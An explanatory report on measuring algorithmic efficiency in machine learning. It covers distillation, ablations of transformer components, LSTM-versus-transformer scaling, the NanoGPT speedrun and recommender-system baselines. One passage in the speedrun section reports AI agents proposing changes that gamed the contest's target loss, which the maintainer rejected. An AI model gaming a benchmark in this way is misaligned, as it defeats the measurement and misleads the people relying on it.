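Distillation lowers a small model's measured compute, because the measurement leaves out the compute used to train the larger model it learned from. DistilBERT, an early example that Epoch AI's newsletter describes, kept 97% of the performance of the language model BERT while using 3% of its training compute. That looks like a 33-fold gain. If BERT's own training is included, the total is 103% of the original compute, so there is no saving. If the large model's training compute is divided among ten small models, each accounts for about 13%, a gain of nearly 8-fold.

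The 2024 study excluded models known to be distilled, and so did the main method of Ho, Denain and colleagues. Including them lowered the Ho estimate only from 6× to 5× a year. Distillation could still matter, because developers often don't disclose it. Ho and colleagues think even leading models such as OpenAI's o3 may have been partly distilled. Many developers now also train on text generated by other models, in amounts they don't publish.

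Scher deliberately kept distilled models in his data, since developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. This is reasonable for catch-up progress, because a group that can cheaply train a dangerous model by copying a public one poses the same risk whether or not its algorithms are better. However, a group without access to the larger model being distilled may not get the measured saving. Distillation also doesn't let a developer reach a capability that no existing model has, so using Scher's rate to forecast the most advanced models would count savings their developers can't get.

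## Rebuilding past gains in controlled experiments

Trend studies can't show which methods reduced the compute that models need. Researchers can look for the causes by training models with old and new methods and comparing them. Gundlach and colleagues did this to explain the 22,000× gain that Ho and colleagues had estimated for language models. They explained less than 100× at the scale of their experiments, and reached 3,360× only by extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023.

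### Reverting one component at a time

An ablation removes or reverts one component of a system to measure what it contributes. Gundlach and colleagues took a modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapped in older components one at a time, and tried at least three learning rates for each version. They compared the compute each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss that all of them reached. At that loss, a model typically gives the right token a 1 in 200 chance, so these were very weak models.

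| Change from old to new | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Rescaling the network's signals before each calculation instead of after it | 1.87× |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position encoding (how the network tracks word order) | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of rescaling (RMSNorm) | 1.09× |
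| Newer learning-rate schedule | under 1.05× |

An ablation can itself create a weak baseline. The old component has to work with settings and other components that researchers chose for its replacement, so it may do worse than it did in its original system. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car might perform far worse than the original Model T, and the test would overstate the modern engine's contribution.

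Their results fit this explanation. They built a "Retro" transformer that combined the older activation function, rescaling, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Multiplying the separate gains predicts that the modern version needs 3.55× less compute, but the measured gain was only 1.33×. The size of the discrepancy is uncertain because the 1.33× comes from curves fitted to models of many sizes, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7×, much closer to the prediction.

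Multiplying the separate gains, including the switch from the LSTM, predicted a 21.7× gain, but the measured gain was 7.9×, or 5.9× from individual runs. This result adds little independent evidence, because the 21.7× includes the 3.55× predicted for the transformer components.

In another set of tests, the combined gain from several changes was close to the product of their separate gains. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained two versions of GPT-2, with about 50 million and 110 million parameters. They added layer normalization (a way of rescaling signals), rotary position encoding and FlashAttention, which speeds up the attention calculation on graphics chips. The three changes together gave a gain of 3.48× in the smaller model, where the product was 3.65×, and 1.80× in the larger one, where the product was 1.92×. But the baseline had no layer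 normalization, which the original 2017 transformer used, so the gain from that component is measured against a model that few researchers would have trained.

### A gap that widens with compute

None of these components comes close to explaining a gain in the thousands. Gundlach and colleagues found a better candidate in the switch from LSTMs to transformers. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million, all on 40 tokens per parameter. For each design they fitted a curve to the best results:

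L − 1.9 = A / C^α

Here L is the loss, C is the training compute, A and α are constants fitted to each design, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model can remove. The exponent α, which sets how quickly extra compute reduces the loss, was 0.093 for the modern transformer, 0.089 for the Retro transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Multiplying compute by ten therefore cuts the loss above 1.9 by about 19% for the modern transformer but only about 14% for the LSTM.

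The LSTM and transformer curves have different slopes, so the compute-equivalent gain grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the scale of 2017 training runs, the curves imply that it would need about 77 times as much. The two transformer curves are nearly parallel, so Gundlach and colleagues treat the components added after 2017 as giving the same gain at every scale.

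Sanderson and colleagues had proposed a similar distinction between compute-dependent improvements, which help little or even hurt at small scale but help a lot at large scale, and compute-independent ones, which help about equally at both. They classed the transformer as compute-dependent and put its gain at 20× to 50×. They got that estimate by dividing the published training compute of rival translation systems by the transformer's, without rerunning the rivals. The upper end also compares a single transformer with an ensemble, which combines several separately trained networks and so uses far more compute than any one of them.

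Their experiments only weakly support the distinction between compute-dependent and compute-independent changes. Two changes to the attention calculation, both classed as compute-dependent, hurt the smaller model and only roughly matched the baseline in the larger one. The combined gain from the three compute-independent changes fell by about half from the smaller model to the larger.

### Splitting compute between model size and data

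How much compute a developer wastes by making a model too large for its training text also depends on scale. In 2020 Kaplan and colleagues recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. The 2022 study behind DeepMind's Chinchilla model recommended increasing parameters and training tokens about equally. With ten times as much compute, the model becomes 5.4 times as large and the data 1.9 times as large under the Kaplan rule, compared with 2.8 and 3.5 times under the Chinchilla rule.

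Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from switching from the Kaplan rule to the Chinchilla rule, without training any models. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula for loss is correct, used it to calculate the loss from following the Kaplan rule, and found how much compute the Chinchilla rule needs to reach the same loss. With 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs, their figure for a 2023 training run, the Kaplan rule gives a model with about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion training tokens. With the same compute, the Chinchilla rule gives about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens. Following the Chinchilla rule, a developer would need 3.7 times less compute to match the Kaplan model's loss. The table shows what their formula gives at other scales.

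| Training compute under the Kaplan rule (FLOPs) | Gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁷ | 1.5× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |
| 10²⁵ | 46× |

The gain from replacing the Kaplan rule with the Chinchilla rule nearly vanishes around 10¹⁹ FLOPs, so small experiments could easily have missed the mistake in the earlier rule. Later researchers traced it to Kaplan's small models, incomplete parameter counts, and a warm-up of fixed length. Part of the gain therefore came from correcting a poorly tuned experiment that had misled much of the field. The calculation assumes that developers followed the Kaplan rule and then the Chinchilla rule, but Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the recipe behind many models is unknown.

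### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues combined these results at 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs. They used a 2× gain from earlier studies for mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only part of the network for each token. They also reduced the gains that don't depend on scale, to account for the shortfall they had found when combining components.

| Source of the gain | Gain by 2023 | Share of the logarithm of the total |
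|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer that follows the Kaplan rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan rule to Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the components added after 2017 | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes therefore account for 88% of the total. A gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023 is about 2.1× a year, compared with the 2.83× that Ho and colleagues found. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that better data, better ways of splitting text into tokens, errors in the slopes, or many small innovations could account for the remaining factor of 6.5.

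The total improvement from algorithms is far lower at small scale. They estimate that it may be only 20× at 10¹⁶ FLOPs, less than the 32× that a decade of Moore's law would give. They also reach a more generous estimate of 76×, at roughly the scale of their ablations, by multiplying the 7.9× they measured by other studies' estimates of 2× for mixture-of-experts, 3× for data and 1.6× for tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. Their own ablations suggest that multiplying separate gains in full overstates the total.

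### How much depends on the LSTM baseline

The 352× figure is valid only if the LSTM was as well tuned as the transformer at every scale. Gundlach and colleagues kept most of the settings that Melis and colleagues had used, but checked two choices themselves. Removing dropout lowered the loss of a small LSTM from 6.5 to 5.9, and one layer worked better than two at every size. They also tested eight learning rates at each of 11 sizes, using a twentieth of the training data, and fitted a formula that gives the best rate for any size. They ran the same learning rate search for the transformers.

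Many papers take less care with an old method, but Gundlach and colleagues adjusted only the learning rate as the models grew, keeping the batch size, weight decay and relative length of the warm-up fixed. They concede that better settings could narrow the gap and change the slopes. They found very little published work on scaling LSTMs, while researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers. They also point out that researchers long considered plain gradient descent inherently worse than Adam for transformers, until a 2025 study found only a very small difference with the right settings.

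A weak baseline can distort the estimate more here than in an ordinary comparison, because the results are extrapolated. If the LSTM wasted the same share of compute at every size, the error in the final gain would be no larger than that waste. But if its tuning got worse as it grew, the slope of its scaling curve would be wrong, and extrapolation would multiply the error.

Gundlach and colleagues fitted the LSTM's slope to runs of at least 10¹⁶ FLOPs, and by the standard approximation their largest LSTM used only about 10¹⁷. If better settings had lowered that LSTM's loss by about 0.04 and left the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs unchanged, the difference between the LSTM and transformer slopes would have been a quarter smaller. In the rerun that Wen and colleagues started from reasonable AdamW settings, adjusting warm-up and batch size lowered the loss by almost as much, 0.035.

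In their sensitivity analysis, making the difference in slopes a quarter smaller cuts the total gain from 3,360× to 485×, and making it a quarter larger raises the gain to 35,860×. These calculations hold the predicted loss at 10¹⁶ FLOPs fixed. Holding the constant A fixed instead gives a range of 17× to 2.16 million×, but this also changes the predicted losses in the range where they have measurements. The two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain in either case.

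Anson Ho, writing in Epoch AI's Gradient Updates newsletter about an earlier version of the paper, objected that it extrapolates across five orders of magnitude. The extrapolation is longer for the LSTM. The published curves imply that the transformer uses 1.3 × 10²² FLOPs and that an LSTM would need more than 10²⁵ to match it, about 100 million times the compute used to train the largest LSTM in the experiments.

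The range is so wide that the rough agreement between 3,360× and 22,000× is only weak evidence for either number. The estimate by Ho and colleagues also has a wide interval.

### Why the rate depends on the reference algorithm

If the gap between two algorithms widens with compute, progress measured against the older one continues even when nobody improves the newer one. On the fitted curves, each tenfold increase in the transformer's compute widens its advantage over the LSTM by about 2.4×. Compute in notable training runs has grown about 4.1× a year, so a developer who only trains larger versions of the same transformer appears to gain well over 50% a year in algorithmic efficiency when measured against the LSTM.

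This is why a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers can improve by 63% a year against LSTMs but not at all against dense transformers, which use the whole network for every token. Both rates are correct. The 63% is how fast the saving from having abandoned LSTMs grows, while a developer who wants to know whether this year's algorithm is better than last year's needs the second rate, which is zero. A forecaster who uses the transformer's curve to estimate how much extra compute improves performance, then adds 63% a year for algorithmic progress, counts the transformer's steeper slope twice, once as a return on compute and once as progress in algorithms.

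The zero depends on assuming that mixture-of-experts gives the same gain at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) challenges this assumption. It cites one study that estimates a gain of 7× at 10²² FLOPs and another that estimates 20× at 10²⁰, and in both the gain keeps growing with compute. The estimates differ widely, but if the gain does grow with compute, the series would also show some progress against dense transformers.

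### Separating model recipes from training data

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data. In September 2026 a separate team published one covering 2019 to 2025. For each year, the team chose a published recipe for building and training a model, from GPT-2 to the open model OLMo 2, and a public collection of text. The earliest collection, OpenWebText, contains about 9 billion tokens from web pages linked on Reddit. The latest, UltraFineWeb, uses much larger scrapes of the web and a trained filter to select useful text.

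The team trained all 49 combinations of model recipe and data at 3.16 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs, and some of them at other amounts of compute from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOPs. Loss isn't comparable between models trained on different text, so they compared models by their average score on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10¹⁹ FLOPs, better data had reduced the compute needed by a factor of 12.0 by 2025, and better model recipes had reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

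Multiplying the recipe gain by the data gain gives about 44×, but changing both from their 2019 to their 2025 versions gave only 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years. The team had described the gains as mostly independent because adding a recipe effect and a data effect explained 88% of the variation in test scores across the 49 combinations.

These results are compatible because the 88% measures scores at one compute budget, while the 15× and 44× measure compute. Most of the 49 scores can fit an additive pattern even if the newest recipe combined with the newest data scores below it. The remaining 12% includes both noise and interactions, and the team trained each of the 49 combinations only once.

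Noise could explain part of the threefold difference but probably not all of it, since the difference is a little over two standard errors if the team's error estimates are independent. Another possible cause is that some gains grow with compute. The newest combination needs only about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs to match the 2019 one at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, and those gains would be smaller at that scale. In either case, a forecaster who multiplied the separate yearly rates of 1.24× for recipes and 1.51× for data would get 1.87× a year instead of 1.57×.

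The table compares the product of the separate gains with the combined gain in each experiment. The last column shows the logarithm of the combined gain divided by the logarithm of the product.

| Changes combined | Product of separate gains | Measured together | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four transformer components, Gundlach and colleagues | 3.55× | 1.33× (2.7× from individual runs) | 23% (78%) |
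| The same components and the switch from LSTMs | 21.7× | 7.9× (5.9×) | 67% (58%) |
| Three components, smaller model, Sanderson and colleagues | 3.65× | 3.48× | 96% |
| Three components, larger model | 1.92× | 1.80× | 90% |
| Model recipes and data, 2019 to 2025 | 44× | 15× | 71% |

The combined gain is smaller than the product in every row, but the shortfall varies too much to give a standard correction.

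Baseline quality also affects how much of the gain is credited to data and how much to recipes. The team estimated learning rates for the older recipes from a limited search, but for OLMo 2 they used settings that its developers had published for small models. If the older recipes were less well tuned, the real gain from recipes is below 3.7×. The team checked that the learning rates were close to the best at one budget, but they warn that, because tuning was limited, the recipe gains are more uncertain than their error bars indicate. In one respect, their baseline was stronger than a real 2019 model, because they chose the best split between parameters and tokens for every recipe, though by the formula above this matters little at 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

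The measured gain from training data depends heavily on the tests used. Models trained on The Pile, a 2020 collection that includes medical papers, computer code and patents, did much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. The team suggests that such text helps little on multiple-choice questions in ordinary English.

The data gain may also shrink at larger scale. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (2024) reports this effect for models trained on a fixed pool of 128 million image-text pairs. With little training, models did best on only the top 10–20% of the data. With 20 times as much training, the ranking reversed and the least selective filter worked best, because models given the smaller sets repeated the same examples many times.

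### Why the experiments give lower rates

Small experiments give rates well below the 2.83× a year from the trend study. The recipe-and-data experiment gives 1.57× a year, and the 20× gain at 10¹⁶ FLOPs is about 1.35× a year over a decade. Either the trend studies overstate progress, or small experiments miss gains that appear only at scale.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a February 2026 post, argues that the trend studies are misleading. Suppose the transformer was N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. If developers switched to transformers in 2018 and changed nothing else, a trend study would still record a further tenfold gain by 2025, or about 39% a year. The author, who claims no expertise in the subject, estimates that other improvements to architectures and training methods since 2018 total less than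 10×, or about 30% a year, excluding better data and longer contexts.

Small experiments also appear to miss real gains. Gundlach and colleagues trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, so they could not measure the benefit of methods for handling long texts. They also did not measure improvements that make training more stable or faster without reducing the number of FLOPs. If mixture-of-experts designs help more at larger scale, as Forethought argues, the 2× gain counted for them in the total is too low.

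Small experiments can also overstate gains. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank as models grew, as did the gains from layer normalization and rotary encoding in the tests by Sanderson and colleagues. A gain measured at small scale is therefore not a lower bound on the gain at larger scale.

The two explanations conflict less than they seem to. A developer who trained an LSTM at today's scale would need vastly more compute, so the large savings in the trend studies may be real. But that doesn't mean the same rate would continue if compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with two formulas. Forecasters usually assume that capability is A × T, where A is the efficiency of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the extreme alternative, capability is min(A, T) × T, so once A exceeds T, better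 algorithms add nothing until compute grows.

The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues stopped around 10¹⁷ FLOPs, so they don't show conclusively that the usual formula is wrong, although Cunningham and colleagues say they do. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large scale because compute was growing. With a fixed supply of compute, researchers might look for different algorithms and find some that work well at small scale. Experiments on past algorithms can't test this, because they include only the methods that researchers chose to develop.

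Scale dependence doesn't explain all recent progress either. Ho notes that capabilities improved in the year before his February 2026 article without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

There is better evidence for some scale dependence than for its estimated size. Droppo and Elibol found in 2021 that transformers also improve faster with scale than LSTMs on speech, although studies of some other designs found little difference in slope. Researchers could test the size directly by training well-tuned LSTMs beyond 10¹⁷ FLOPs. Based on the published curves, an LSTM trained with 10¹⁹ FLOPs would do only as well as a transformer trained with about 2 × 10¹⁷, a gap of about 50×. If better tuning cut that gap to 25×, the same extrapolation would give a total of a few hundred× for 2023 instead of 3,360×.

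## The NanoGPT speedrun as a record of progress

The experiments described so far rebuilt old methods years after their invention. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model quickly, has recorded each improvement as it happened, with code and dates. Between May 2024 and March 2026, contestants cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a speedup of about 6.5× a year. Two researchers who studied the contest estimated algorithmic progress since 2019 at only about 1.6× a year. Most of the difference comes from the contest's starting program.

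### How the contest works

The NanoGPT speedrun started from llm.c, a program that Andrej Karpathy wrote to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. On a machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, it took 45 minutes to reach a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a large collection of web text. Contestants try to reach the same loss on the same kind of machine in less time. The AI researcher Keller Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, publishes the code for the records and a short list of rules:

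- Contestants may not change the training text or the test text.
- An entry's average loss must be 3.28 or lower, and contestants must submit enough runs to show this at a significance level of p < 0.01.
- Contestants may not use certain compiler settings that save a few seconds of training but can add half an hour of untimed preparation.

Under the second rule, if an entry's true average loss were above 3.28, runs as good as the submitted ones would occur less than 1% of the time. The rule tests only the loss, not the speed. A copy of the November 2024 rules that BlinkDL keeps in *Modded-NanoGPT-RWKV* has no significance test, so the records down to about 7 minutes came before this rule.

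Contestants account for differences in speed between machines by rerunning the current record on their own. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures the abilities of AI systems, gives an example in which the official record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on a contestant's machine. With the contestant's changes, it took 86.22 seconds. The maintainer verified the 0.52-second improvement and subtracted it from the official time, which gave a new record of 85.58 seconds. Comparing the contestant's new time directly with the official record would have made the improvement look like a slowdown.

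### A strong baseline at every step but the first

In the speedrun, the baseline is the fastest program anyone has submitted, and a contestant who finds better settings for it can claim a record for that alone. Record 18 came from lowering a cap on the model's output scores from 30 to 15, which cut the time from 3.57 to 3.4 minutes. The next contestant with a new idea had to beat the program with the better cap.

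Each record is the baseline for the next, so errors in the middle of the chain cancel out of the total speedup, but any weakness in the original 45-minute program still inflates it.

The later baselines are strong but not perfect. According to METR, the compiled code had ignored one of the program's settings for months before an AI agent noticed the bug while working on record 72. There was also little competition at the start. Jordan set the second record with AdamW in June 2024, and nobody beat it until he and Jeremy Bernstein set the third four months later.

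That third record introduced Muon. Jordan and his collaborators had worked out much of the design in an earlier contest on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. An ordinary update to a matrix of parameters can be much larger in some directions than in others, and Muon makes it roughly the same size in all of them. Doing this exactly would take too long, so Muon approximates it with a few matrix multiplications, as Bernstein and Newhouse had suggested in 2024. The resulting sizes are between about 0.68 and 1.13 instead of exactly 1.

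Muon cut the record from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes, a gain of 1.26×, which is close to the 1.3× that Wen and colleagues measured on small models. Two later records refined Muon and spread its calculations across the eight chips, bringing the combined gain from the three records to about 1.6×. As varunneal notes, the developers of the large Chinese model GLM-4.5 later used Muon, as Moonshot did for Kimi K2.

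### Splitting the 31-fold speedup

In April 2026 METR sorted 77 records from 36 contributors by where the main idea came from. Imported ideas came straight from a paper or software library, adapted ideas were significant changes to existing work, and invented ideas originated in the contest. The yearly rates in the table are calculated from METR's 22-month totals, so the first is 31 raised to the power 12/22.

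| Ideas counted | Speedup | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|
| All (imported 6.7×, adapted 3.0×, invented 1.6×) | 31× | 6.5× |
| Adapted and invented | 4.8× | 2.4× |
| Invented only | 1.6× | 1.3× |

The rate falls from 6.5× to 2.4× without the imported ideas because the starting program lagged behind methods that other developers already used. In comments preserved in Trendshift's *AI prompts* copy of the contest page, the organizers describe llm.c as closer to a replication of GPT-2 than to optimized training, and they call many of the techniques in the records standard. Nine days after the starting date, Jordan had cut the time to 31.4 minutes by tuning the learning rate and adding rotary position encoding, a 1.43× gain from changes that the baseline could have included.

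The dates show the same thing without any classification.

| Period | Training time (minutes) | Speedup | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 to January 2025 (first 20 records) | 45 to 2.99 | 15× | about 70× |
| January 2025 to March 2026 | 2.99 to 1.43 | 2.1× | about 1.9× |

METR classed only one of the first 20 records, Muon, as invented, compared with a third of the later ones. Progress after the catch-up phase was uneven. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* (2025) describes how the record stayed near 3 minutes until July 2025, then fell by a fifth in three months. Most of that drop came from one hobbyist who had been studying language models in his spare time for six months. Progress was close to zero in the first half of 2025, then ran at about 2.4× a year over the next three months.

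METR's categories are rough. One researcher sorted the records with help from Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and many cases need judgment. For example, Muon counts as invented, although Jordan traces it to earlier work. Counting it as adapted would lower the invented gain from 1.6× to about 1.3×, or 1.1× a year. Many records also combine several changes, such as Record 5, which added four.

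Some imported ideas are recent. Record 12 cut the time from 7.2 to 5.03 minutes, mainly by adopting FlexAttention, a software feature that had just come out. Excluding every import therefore leaves out some progress the field made during the contest, while keeping the adaptations includes some it made years earlier, so the 2.4× figure could be too high or too low as an estimate of the field's current rate.

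The weak starting program also distorts estimates of how much research an improvement takes. METR estimates that each 1% speedup took about $200 of labor before roughly record 19 and about $2,500 afterwards. Early contestants were using results that other researchers had already produced. These figures come from interviews with two contributors and an AI model's guesses of the hours spent on each record, which matched the contributors' own figures poorly. Even so, the difference is about twelvefold, so an estimate of returns to research would depend heavily on which phase it used.

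### Twenty-two months or seven years

Hans Gundlach, who led the controlled experiments on LSTMs and transformers, used the speedrun for a second estimate in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), finding that the FLOPs needed to reach the target loss fell 1.61× a year from 2019 to 2026. That compounds to about 28× over seven years, close to the contest's 31×. Gundlach treats the starting program as a stand-in for the methods of 2019, when OpenAI released GPT-2, and spreads the gain over the years since then. Spreading it over the 22 months of the contest instead gives the rate of 6.5× a year.

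The longer period is better for estimating the field's progress because llm.c kept GPT-2's basic design. However, llm.c isn't a perfect stand-in for the 2019 original, since Karpathy used newer training text and well-optimized software. The 1.61× leaves out any efficiency that llm.c had already gained over the original, which would make the figure too low. Tricks that work only in the contest make it too high.

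Gundlach measured FLOPs, which don't reflect gains from faster software. He used AI models to estimate the FLOPs behind each record and found that such gains added only about 1.1× over the contest. A rough check supports this estimate, since by early 2025 training time had fallen 15-fold and the number of training tokens had fallen 14-fold, from 10 billion to 0.73 billion.

He also points out that the speedrun's 1.61× a year is very close to the 1.58× that his team's earlier experiments imply for training runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOPs. The agreement is partly a coincidence, because the earlier figure covers 2012 to 2023 and includes the switch from LSTMs to transformers. For 2019 to 2023, the only years both estimates cover, the experiments imply a total gain of 2.85×, while 1.61× a year gives 6.77×. To explain the gap, Gundlach suggests that the contest's tricks may not scale, that contestants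 may have over-optimized for the benchmark, and that his own experiments may have left out some innovations. The 6.77× also assumes steady progress, since the speedrun has no measurements from those years.

METR reports that Parker Whitfill independently reached a similar yearly rate of 1.6× to 1.7× in FLOPs. But the totals look very different. Whitfill finds that training on the same hardware has become 707× faster since 2019, while Gundlach finds a 75-fold fall in cost.

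### The cost of reproducing GPT-2

The 75-fold figure matches the drop in the cost of training the largest GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it for a week on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips. At $8 per chip per hour, that cost about $43,000, according to documentation hosted by Mintlify for a related contest. Other estimates run to $50,000. In 2024 Karpathy reproduced the model for $672.

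Gundlach splits the fall in cost into three parts:

- Hardware accounts for about 10×, because an H100 performs that many more FLOPs per dollar.
- Karpathy needed about 3× fewer FLOPs, since he trained on roughly 30 billion tokens instead of 100 billion.
- Faster software and better use of the chips account for the remaining 2× or so.

The threefold saving in FLOPs comes partly from correcting a weak baseline. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on the same text many times, which teaches a model less than new text does. Gundlach argues that OpenAI could have trained GPT-2 much more efficiently by using more text without repetition, even without higher-quality data.

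None of these factors is precise. OpenAI never published the number of passes, and estimates range from 10 to 100. Gundlach used 10, partly because 20 would have implied that software had become less efficient since 2019. He warns that his inputs could be off by a factor of four.

Without the hardware gain, the 75× falls to about 7.5×. Multiplying that by the speedrun's 31× gives about 230×, about a third of Whitfill's 707×, though the two factors come from models of different sizes. Gundlach also combined the speedrun's gains with improvements in data and its use. For the smallest GPT-2, this raised the total from about 30× to about 300×, or 2.2× a year, closer to Ho and colleagues' 2.83×. He considers the data factor hard to interpret because it depends on scale and on a single test of sentence completion.

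### Gains that may not carry over

Contestants optimize for one loss, one model size and one machine, and some of their gains depend on all three. The program has a small group of adjustable numbers that set the strength of various connections, and it ran noticeably faster with 56 or 72 of them than with 64, probably because of how the chips read memory. The maintainer rejects the most extreme cases. When METR showed him changes that AI agents had proposed, he turned down one that stopped training as soon as the loss reached 3.28 and another that froze part of the network just before that point.

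Jordan concedes that some of the methods are unlikely to work at larger scale, especially those that impose extra structure on the network, such as the cap on output scores. In January 2025 he scaled the speedrun program up to match a 350-million-parameter baseline and cut the training time from 5.8 hours to 29.3 minutes, a gain of 11.9× when the speedup on the small model was 15×. An October 2024 version, scaled to 1.5 billion parameters, matched GPT-2 on a sentence-completion test for $233, compared with Jordan's estimate of $576 for Karpathy's program. This was a gain of 2.5×, when the speedup on the small model was about 3.5×. Most of the speedup carried over in both tests, but the share was smaller for the larger model, and today's leading models are far larger than either.

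The speedrun's rules forbid changing the training text, so its records leave out what may be the larger source of progress, better data. In the 2019 to 2025 experiment on recipes and data, better data produced about three times the gain of better recipes. In January 2025, a contestant who replaced the tokenizer finished in 2.77 minutes, when the official record was 2.99, but the result did not count.

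The list of records also omits failed ideas, which took up most of the time of both contributors METR interviewed. One contributor tried about 30 ideas over three days, and only one worked. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) reports dozens of failed experiments before a change that saved 0.6 seconds. The two contributors estimated that six of their records, worth 9.8% in total, had taken 142 hours. That estimate excludes about 500 hours that one of them spent over a year thinking about and discussing ideas. Spread over his 18 records, those hours would roughly double the time per record.

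## Why some subfields accumulate progress and others do not

The NanoGPT speedrun accumulates gains partly because every entrant has to beat the fastest existing program. Most research fields have no such rule. Ho and colleagues note that some areas of computer science stagnate while others improve rapidly. Forecasters would like to tell these areas apart before anyone reruns the old methods.

Five conditions might explain why gains accumulate in some fields:

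- Researchers agree on one target, meaning a fixed test and a fixed way of scoring it.
- Entrants can't avoid a comparison with the strongest existing method.
- Anyone can rerun a method cheaply.
- Entrants can't see the test data.
- People outside research use the methods and adopt only those that work.

### The Netflix Prize and MovieLens

The most informative comparison is between two benchmarks for predicting how a viewer will rate a film. On MovieLens 10M, the collection of ten million ratings discussed earlier, five years of new methods failed to beat a careful rerun of an old one. The Netflix Prize offered an award to the first team to cut the error of Netflix's own system, 0.9514, by 10%. A team did so in 2009, after about three years. Rendle and colleagues ask why the Prize produced well-tuned versions of simple methods and MovieLens did not.

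Researchers on both benchmarks used matrix factorization, which represents each viewer and each film as a list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Contestants in the Netflix Prize kept retuning it. An early version by Simon Funk had an error of 0.93 on the practice ratings, or about 0.923 on the ratings behind the public leaderboard. Later teams got the same basic model down to 0.8985, which is about a quarter of the reduction the Prize required. For comparison, the winning error fell by less than 0.01 between the progress prizes of 2007 and 2008.

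On MovieLens, papers reported errors of 0.8256, 0.803 and 0.7830 for mathematically the same model. The first two errors came from the same training method, which reached 0.7720 when Rendle and colleagues ran it. The three published errors differ by up to 0.043, more than twice the improvement reported for new methods between 2013 and 2017. By the end of the Netflix Prize, in contrast, teams using two different training methods had reached errors of 0.8985 and 0.8998.

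Rendle and colleagues attribute the difference between the Netflix Prize and MovieLens research to rewards. Prize contestants gained from a lower error no matter how they achieved it. A researcher who gets a good score from an old method has little to publish, because reviewers judge papers largely on novelty. All the scores for older methods that Rendle and colleagues collected from the MovieLens literature came from papers promoting something newer. Those papers ranked Bayesian matrix factorization among the worst methods, although Prize contestants had found it the best way to train a matrix factorization model. When Rendle and colleagues reran the older methods, those that had done best in the Prize also did best on MovieLens.

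This isn't a controlled experiment, since the Prize also had money, a leaderboard and hidden test data. But two of the other explanations fit the evidence poorly.

Sharing data and code lets anyone check a result, but it does not fully explain why some subfields advance and others do not. The MovieLens baselines stayed wrong for years even though the data was public, the test procedure was simple, there were many free implementations of the old methods, and inventors often released their own code. Rerunning someone's code with the settings they chose reproduces their poor score.

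The other explanation is that hidden test data prevented teams from winning the Netflix Prize by overfitting. The organizers withheld a set of ratings, reported each team's error on half of them, and used the other half to choose the winner. Teams could have tuned their models to the reported scores, but the rankings on the two halves differ only slightly, so repeated testing did little harm in the Prize. The problems on MovieLens came from badly run baselines.

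### Metric learning since 2006

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search and face verification. Many papers in the field propose a new loss function. Two classic ones date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls matching images together and pushes other pairs at least a set distance apart. The triplet loss requires each image to be closer to a match than to a non-match by a set margin.

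Many metric learning papers claimed to more than double the accuracy of the older contrastive loss. In *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) tuned 13 losses with 50 rounds of automated search each. They chose settings without using the test images and averaged ten final runs. The table gives the percentage of test images whose nearest neighbor belonged to the same category, on three standard datasets.

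| Loss | Year | Birds (CUB200) | Cars (Cars196) | Online products (SOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No metric-learning training | | 51.1 | 46.9 | 50.7 |
| Contrastive | 2006 | 68.1 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Triplet | 2006 | 64.2 | 79.1 | 72.7 |
| Normalized softmax | 2017 | 65.7 | 83.2 | 75.7 |
| CosFace | 2018 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 75.8 |
| ArcFace | 2019 | 67.5 | 85.4 | 76.2 |
| SoftTriple | 2019 | 67.3 | 84.5 | 76.1 |
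| FastAP | 2019 | 63.2 | 78.5 | 72.6 |

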